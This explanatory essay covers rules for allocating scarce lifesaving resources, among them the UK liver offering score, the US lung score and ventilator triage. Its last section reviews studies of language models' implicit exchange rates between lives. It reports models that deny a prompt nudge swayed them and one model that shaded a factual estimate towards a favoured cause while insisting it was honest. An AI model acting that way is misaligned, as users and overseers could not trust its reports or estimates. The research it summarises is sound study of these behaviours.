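| | Most years of life | Ignores who gets the years |
| Social usefulness | Future usefulness | People disagree about who is useful |
| | Reward for past sacrifice | Requires intrusive inquiries |

Suppose a hospital can save either one 20-year-old, who would live another 60 years, or three 70-year-olds, who would live another 10 years each. Saving the three would save more lives, but saving the one would save 60 years of life rather than 30. Persad and colleagues think both the number of lives and the number of years matter, so a rule cannot rely on only one of them. They are warier of judging patients by social usefulness, as a Seattle committee did in the 1960s when it favoured parents and churchgoers in allocating dialysis machines.

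Persad and colleagues' own "complete lives" system rejects "first come, first served" and "sickest first" and combines most of the other allocation principles. People aged roughly 15 to 40 get the highest priority, because they have formed plans and received years of care and education but have not yet lived a full life. Critics replied that this discriminates unfairly against children. Persad and colleagues call the system a framework, not an algorithm, and do not state how many years of life outweigh an extra life saved. Anyone deciding which patient to offer a liver needs that number or a substitute for it.

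### The British liver score

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, began offering most livers from donors who had died of brain injury through a national list, instead of leaving allocation to the regions. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a simulation had compared allocation by need, results and benefit, and allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

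The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to make two predictions for each person on the list:

transplant benefit score = days alive in the next five years with this liver − days alive in the next five years without it

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers stopped at five years because longer-term data were not readily available.

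The limit has a large effect on young patients. Suppose Maya, who is 30, would live 3 more years without a transplant and 35 with one. George, who is 62, would live 1 more year without a transplant and 14 with one. These figures are invented, and the example assumes the predictions are certain.

| Period counted | Maya's gain | George's gain | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | George |
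| 10 years | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | George |
| 20 years | 20 − 3 = 17 | 14 − 1 = 13 | Maya |
| No limit | 35 − 3 = 32 | 14 − 1 = 13 | Maya |

Maya ranks first only if the formula covers more than 16 years, so extending the period from five years to ten would not have helped her.

One argument for still offering George the liver is that he has a year to live, while Maya has three years in which another liver may arrive. Persad and colleagues reject this reasoning when organs are always scarce, because a later liver for Maya is one that somebody else will not get. She may also never reach the top of the list if patients like George keep joining it.

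In 2024, researchers tested the effect of age by modelling scores for 1,808 patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed, with synthetic values for some of the data. By the usual measures, patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was 1,317 days, against 706 for the younger group. Both groups could expect to survive about 1,600 of the 1,826 days with a transplant, but without one the older patients could expect 263 days and the younger ones 861. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the list. The American and Eurotransplant formulas favoured neither age group.

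Because predicted survival after a transplant is about the same for nearly everyone, the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without one. A formula meant to maximise benefit had largely become a way of treating the sickest first, which is one of the two principles that Persad and colleagues would exclude.

Measuring survival benefit over a longer period would not necessarily rank the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* reports an average gain of 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. These averages also cover a limited period, so they leave out some of the years the youngest gain.

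### Cancer, and how people found the errors

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised a stranger mistake in the formula. It predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, and so gave the patient with cancer a lower score. In the formula's first three years, not counting a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

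Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this happened because statisticians had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the error appears only when somebody runs the same patient through both.

One patient group warned as early as 2015, before the scheme began, that a five-year limit would understate what younger people gain, but the formula did not change. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had asked the NHS how the score worked and was repeatedly told she would not understand. She worked out how it treated younger people by using an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal.

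A liver specialist overstated the case by telling the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The transplant service replied that, in three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 by other routes. Those numbers do not show how many would have received one under a fairer rule.

### What the transplant service has changed

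By 2020, monitors were already worried about the number of offers to cancer patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Statisticians re-estimated the formula and got unexpected results, which NHS Blood and Transplant traced partly to which year's patients they had used as a baseline. The new estimates, meant to correct the bias against cancer patients, took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 the service also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, but it kept the five-year limit.

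NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that a September 2019 update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change into the liver scheme, altering which patients appeared on the list for an offer. The service removed the change after eight days.

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked the service to publish the calculation in a form people could understand, review the weight given to age and consider patients' quality of life. One patient had waited more than three years and become too ill to work. An official review later reached similar conclusions. Its draft recommended a score based on need, no unadjusted use of age, and an appeals process, according to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response. The review also found that the service had not carried out some agreed changes in more than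 five years. Manas (2025) reports in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete by December 2025 and moving to implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's description of the scheme still named the old score.

Even so, the scheme has probably saved lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, while survival after transplants did not worsen. Later results are less clear. Before the change, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 6 to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and national sharing began at the same time as the score, so their effects are hard to separate.

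Allocation rules can also be corrected quickly once the public is angry enough, as happened with heart transplants in the UK. Children ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, and doctors and families complained that children were waiting five times as long. On 2 December 2026, the NHS announced that children would get much higher priority from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

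### The American lung score

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs. In March 2023 it began ranking patients waiting for lungs by a composite score out of 100, which makes it much easier to see how much each factor counts relative to the others.

| Part of the score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
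| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having once donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, height or antibodies | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

The formula assigns points to several of the eight principles. A patient under 18 gets four-fifths as many points as the maximum for urgency. Past donors get a small number of points for their sacrifice. The formula again uses a five-year period to measure predicted survival, but the period has less effect here because survival is only part of the total and children get separate points.

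A committee chose the factors, and then professionals, patients and members of the public compared them in pairs, stating how much more important one was than the other. This avoids a weakness of the kidney-exchange experiment, where a slight preference that everybody shared would have looked like a strong one. Researchers simulated the effects of different weights, and after public consultation the committee set the final weights, informed but not bound by the public's answers.

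In the first year, OPTN recorded more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, although lungs travelled farther. Some of the improvement may have come from a growing supply of donor lungs. Patients with blood type O can receive only type O lungs, which also suit everyone else, and OPTN found that the first version gave these patients too few points to make up for this. Their transplant rate fell, and OPTN raised their points in September 2023, about six months after the launch.

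OPTN intended to extend composite scores to other organs, but progress has been slow. In June 2025 its liver committee was still discussing how the urgency part of the score would work (OPTN, 2025). *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (OPTN, 2026) shows that liver allocation still used an older urgency score the following spring.

### Ventilators in the pandemic

In early 2020 many hospitals expected to run out of ventilators, and US states and hospitals wrote or revised triage rules within weeks. Many of these rules used the SOFA score, which doctors had developed in the 1990s to describe organ failure. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems. A widely copied framework from the University of Pittsburgh converted the total into 1 to 4 priority points and added 2 or 4 for serious long-term illness. Patients with the fewest points had the highest priority.

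Some older plans were much cruder. Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe intellectual disability as possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. The state withdrew the plan in April 2020 after a complaint to the federal government.

Robert Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested the SOFA score on 675 Covid patients who had needed a ventilator. Between a patient who died and one who survived, the score rated the one who died as sicker only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Predictions based on age alone were right 66% of the time. A hospital that used SOFA to choose between two such patients would have been choosing almost at random, though the score would have made the choice look precise.

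Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) looked for racial disparity in the records of more than 100,000 hospital stays. The SOFA score overestimated the risk of death for Black patients, and using it would have wrongly kept 9.4% of them out of the top priority group. Creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, was part of the problem. Long-term kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and someone who has it can have 4 points before catching Covid. If that patient has 5 points for other organs, the kidney points raise the total from 5 to 9 and the Pittsburgh priority score from 1 to 3. Leaving creatinine out reduced the disparity.

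American hospitals mostly avoided having to refuse patients ventilators because of their scores, so researchers found these errors in old records before the rules had done much harm. Nobody could have tested a doctor's unwritten judgment this way.

### Checking a car's rule the same way

A written rule is easier to audit and correct, but its mistakes affect everyone it covers at once. A surgeon who is wrong about cancer affects the patients at one hospital, whereas the error in the British formula affected the whole national list. A faulty planner would likewise affect every car that uses it.

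Cars also lack some of the safeguards in transplant medicine. A hospital can decline a liver, and NHS Blood and Transplant figures show a median of two offers to named patients for each donor, but nobody can decline a swerve on the road worker's behalf. Transplant services can also check their predictions against thousands of results, and they still took years to correct how their formula handled cancer. Choices like the one between the bus and the worker may be too rare for any fleet to collect enough cases for such checks.

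Designers therefore have to find most errors before the car is on the road. They can use the test that exposed the cancer error, changing one detail of a simulated scene and checking whether any change in the car's choice has a reason anyone would defend. The Munich formula fails this test because its choice can change when people who are in no danger are added on the far pavement.

They should also check how far ahead the planner calculates. The Munich planner calculates two seconds ahead. Suppose a swerve avoids the bus but leaves the car across the oncoming lane, where a truck will hit it in the third second. That collision has no weight in the formula, just as Maya's life after the fifth year has none in the liver score.

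## How language models trade lives in tests

The people who designed the liver score knew they were writing a rule about who would live, but companies that build language models usually write no such rule. Training a model on huge amounts of text, and then on ratings of its answers, can unintentionally leave it with a tendency to favour some people over others. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security among the fields where people already use these models to support decisions. If a safety manager asks a model which of two road junctions to repair first, or lets it schedule the repairs itself, any such tendency becomes part of how the organisation allocates harm.

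### Turning choices into exchange rates

No line in a language model states what a life is worth, so researchers infer it from choices. They show the model two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tell it to answer only "A" or "B". They ask about many pairs, in both orders, and fit a scale of utilities to the answers. A common method gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², because the model does not always answer the same way. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

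Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. This is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients.

To find an exchange rate, researchers vary the number of people, N, and fit a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose, using invented figures, that a is 1 for both countries, and b is 0 for country A and 0.7 for country B. Saving one person from B has a utility of 0.7 and saving two people from A has a utility of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the exchange rate is about two lives in A for one in B. If every variance is 0.5, the model will choose one person from B over one from A about 76% of the time, and will split almost evenly between one from B and two from A.

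A rate found by matching numbers has a clearer meaning than the kidney scores, which reflected only how many people agreed. But depending on the curves, the rate can change with the number of people. If a were 0.8 for country B, one person from B would still be worth two from A, but 100 people from B would be worth only 80 from A. The model would favour B in small rescues and A in large ones, so no single rate would describe its choices.

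### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 500 outcomes and 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. The more capable the model, the better a single scale of utilities predicted its choices. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. Their utilities for gambles were also close to the average utility of the possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, and that these systems do not merely reflect biases in the training text.

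OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Its answers may contradict these preferences when someone asks about them directly.

The evidence that models rank outcomes in an overall order is stronger than the evidence for these rates. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and any system that has learned from human writing should rank most such pairs consistently. That does not show that its ranking of nationalities is equally firm. The models were also asked which state of the world they would prefer, but were not told that the people in the other option would die. A model might treat the two options as news, and news of a rescue in a poor country may imply more about the world than the same news from a rich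 one.

On the logarithmic curve, going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. A model that maximised this utility would therefore be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 1 or 100. A planner that minimised expected deaths would take the coin toss, because it saves 50.5 people on average.

The forced choice itself may create some of the inequality. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o consistently valued lives in different countries equally when its rating scale had a neutral midpoint, and unequally when it didn't. Bigman and Gray found much the same in people, most of whom chose equal treatment when they had that option. The neutral answer is better evidence of what the model will endorse, but it doesn't help someone with one ambulance and two callers. If the model has to pick, the forced choice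 is the relevant test, and choosing at random would express equal value better than a steady preference for one nationality.

Developers can change these rates. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played citizens using profiles from US census data. The retraining raised Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. Arctotherium later reran the test on newer models for *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* and found only one, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, that valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. Arctotherium suspected that xAI had intended this.

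The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* extends the forced-choice method to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It ranks people, companies and countries by each model's answers to questions such as whose growing influence it would welcome, so it does not show whether these models still trade lives at unequal rates.

### Larger models and the Moral Machine

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compares models' choices with people's. Takemoto gave dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine to 75 model configurations, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude. Most configurations answered 10,000 dilemmas, while those that reason at length first answered 5,000. Takemoto measured how strongly each of nine factors, such as age or the number of victims, affected a model's choices, then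 calculated the distance between those nine numbers and the human averages.

Larger models were closer to people, and the distance D fell with the number of parameters S according to a power law:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human averages, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained only half of the variation (R² = 0.50), and the sizes of the proprietary models were estimates. Models that reason before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

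A small distance from the human average does not show that a model is morally correct. The average includes a preference for saving high-status people, although most participants in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to ignore status. It also includes a preference for saving the young, with a strength of 0.49. A model that matched people exactly on the other eight factors but ignored age, as German law requires of a driverless car, would be 0.49 away from the human result. Copying the age preference would reduce the distance to zero but break the German rule. Takemoto states that the measure compares models with an average drawn mainly from Western participants and is not a universal moral standard.

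As in the original experiment, the outcome for each person is certain, so a model's score doesn't measure how it would weigh one large risk against many small ones.

### Pulling the lever and refusing the transplant

A company might want a model to follow a rule the company has written down rather than copy the public. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and personal conflicts. Each model answered first without guidance and then with a ranked list of rules. One list put minimising harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots.

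The ten models were small or medium-sized: Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3n E4B, Mistral Small 24B, Mistral Nemo, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and Command-R 7B. All ten pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs, killing one person to save five. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge, nine of the ten did not push in more than half of runs, even when given a list of rules that required it. Most also let five patients die instead of killing a healthy person for the organs.

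This is close to the pattern of human judgment that Foot and Thomson tried to explain. Singh and colleagues attribute the models' pattern to safety training, which teaches models to avoid text that resembles direct harm. Another possible cause is philosophical writing in the training data. The trolley problem is one of the most discussed cases in ethics, and Singh and colleagues accept that training text may have contained such scenarios.

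Every model sometimes chose against the ranked list both with and without instructions, including Mistral Small 24B in 14.0% of cases and Command-R 7B in 27.4%. Singh and colleagues call these cases uncorrectable, but they include two very different kinds of behaviour. One is refusing to cut up a healthy patient whatever the instructions, which is what most people would want from a medical system. The other is failing to apply the rule. Command-R 7B, instructed to put human safety above robots, pushed a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototypes, and its explanation was that the robots could rescue people later. A hospital or carmaker could not predict this failure from the model's good record in the lever scenario.

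GPT-OSS 20B also refused to answer 19.0% of the prompts, and 28.9% of the medical ones. Singh and colleagues counted each refusal as choosing whatever would happen if nobody acted. This seems right for a machine that is already in control, because a car that makes no choice between the bus and the worker still hits one of them or leaves the outcome to chance.

### Whether the answers fit a ranking

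A model cannot be weighing moral values on a stable scale if it judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Wasson and colleagues looked for such cycles in five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with extended reasoning switched off. Each question described two wrongs, such as a physical injury and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. The researchers presented all 21 pairings of seven kinds of wrong at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

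| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits the more likely answer to every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking fits, and every answer has a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings fits | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that passed the strict test. If each of the 21 comparisons in a set were a coin flip, only about one set in 416 would fit a ranking, so the models' choices clearly have some structure.

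But reversing the order of the two wrongs in each pair changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, the ranking almost reversed. A habit of picking whichever option comes first could cause such a reversal. If the pairs always follow the same sequence, this habit could produce a perfect ranking even if the model ignored the wrongs.

Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets of answers. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders, so a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent in their data even though its answers did not depend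 on the question. The low rate of circular choices they report therefore does not rule out the instability that Wasson and colleagues found.

### The same question inside a different task

In use, a model usually has to choose between A and B while writing a report, answering a patient or carrying out a job, rather than in reply to a bare question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices into a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script, and compared the answers with those to the bare question. They collected more than 1.2 million decisions from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One part of the study applied Mazeika and colleagues' method to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions.

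The rankings stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two, where 1 means identical. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and human life was among the least stable subjects. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the smallest. For money and a human life, it was 1.89 times the smallest. An organisation that used such a model for both its reports and its budgets could waste lives just as two managers with different limits do.

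These factors need some care because Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's instead of matching numbers of people, so a utility close to zero can make the ratio jump. They also compared the most extreme of five contexts, while the typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. They did not test GPT-4o, and even a shift by a factor of 2.47 would be too small to turn a rate of ten to one into equality. The results give more reason to doubt the exact rate than its direction.

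Rewording a question matters much less than changing the task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that models' choices in value-laden scenarios were highly stable across wordings, and that their value scores in English and Chinese had correlations of at least 0.954. In a separate test of how Llama 3.3 70B ranks countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording. Earlier researchers had checked mainly for the effects of wording and format, which helps explain why the rates had seemed so stable.

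More capable models did not give more stable answers here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in the school essay, but it did not do so for any region in the bare question, the news article or the Reddit post.

### Nudges that work and nudges that backfire

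Real requests also contain opinions and pleas. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added these to a triage task in which a model chooses between two groups of one to ten people. The groups differed in sex, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning. The researchers tried every nudge in both directions. For example, they told the model that favouring the young would make the user happy, and then that favouring the old would.

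A nudge changed the share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point when the researchers simply repeated the test. In 44% of the cases where a model had seemed impartial on the plain question, nudges shifted its choices more easily towards one group than the other, which a fairness check using only that question would have missed.

Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7% went in the opposite direction to the nudge. DeepSeek, for example, normally saved six old people over five young ones, but after a nudge towards the old, it saved the young in six of eight trials. Such reversals were rare for DeepSeek overall but made up 75% of the significant triage effects for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. GPT-5.2 was also the most consistent model in Wasson and colleagues' test, so a model that answers consistently without a nudge can still be swayed by an extra sentence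 in the prompt.

Asking the model whether it was influenced is a poor check. In 78% of the reversals that Blandfort and colleagues followed up, the model correctly identified the nudge but denied that it had made any difference. Reasoning before answering weakened the effect of emotional appeals and of users' stated preferences, but it made models more likely to copy examples of earlier choices. If a hospital showed a model its past triage decisions, the model might therefore copy them more closely than the hospital intended.

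### From choices to conduct

All these tests ask a model to choose. A separate worry is that a model might act on its preferences when nobody has asked about them, for instance by working harder for the people it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this in DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first measured the utility each model assigned to different political policies and to saving lives of different religions, nationalities and species. The fitted scales predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back from the fitting.

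The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without being told what the sponsor had promised.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
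| Plea to work hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The first figure, from 8,400 pairs, is indistinguishable from chance. The other figures show that the models could vary the quality of their essays and that the judges could detect the difference. So a model that consistently ranked one nationality's lives above another's did not write a better essay to save the lives it ranked higher.

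This is reassuring about models that might pursue goals of their own, but much less reassuring about allocation. A triage assistant can favour one patient without having a motive, because a nurse may ask it who should go first, and that question is much like a forced choice.

A model's choices in one setting may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard one-off questions with their moves in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in their answers than in their moves. A questionnaire may therefore overstate how generous a model would be in a negotiation.

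Values also appear to affect models' answers to questions that seem purely factual. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. In one run, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was no more than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised down to 36 million, while insisting that its answer was honest. Most of the models tested showed some bias in this task. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is at odds with Zhou and Ackerman's result. The results may differ because the estimate or transfer settles the outcome directly, whereas a better essay only improves the odds of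 winning a competition.

Betley and colleagues stress that the biases are often small and that they did not test high-stakes work. But the finding matters for anyone who follows Kim and colleagues in separating values from facts, taking the rule from moral theory and using a model only to estimate probabilities. In version 2 of the bus example, a small change in the worker's estimated risk is enough to reverse the decision. A model biased towards children could lower that estimate slightly, and the rule would then steer the car into the worker, even though no one had changed a weight.

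A forced-choice test would not catch this, because it records which option a particular version of a model picks when it must choose. An organisation can look for the bias in the model's actual work by giving it the same task twice, with the two groups swapped, and comparing the estimates as well as the final choices. It would have to repeat the test with its own prompts whenever the model changes, because a result for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not hold for the next version.
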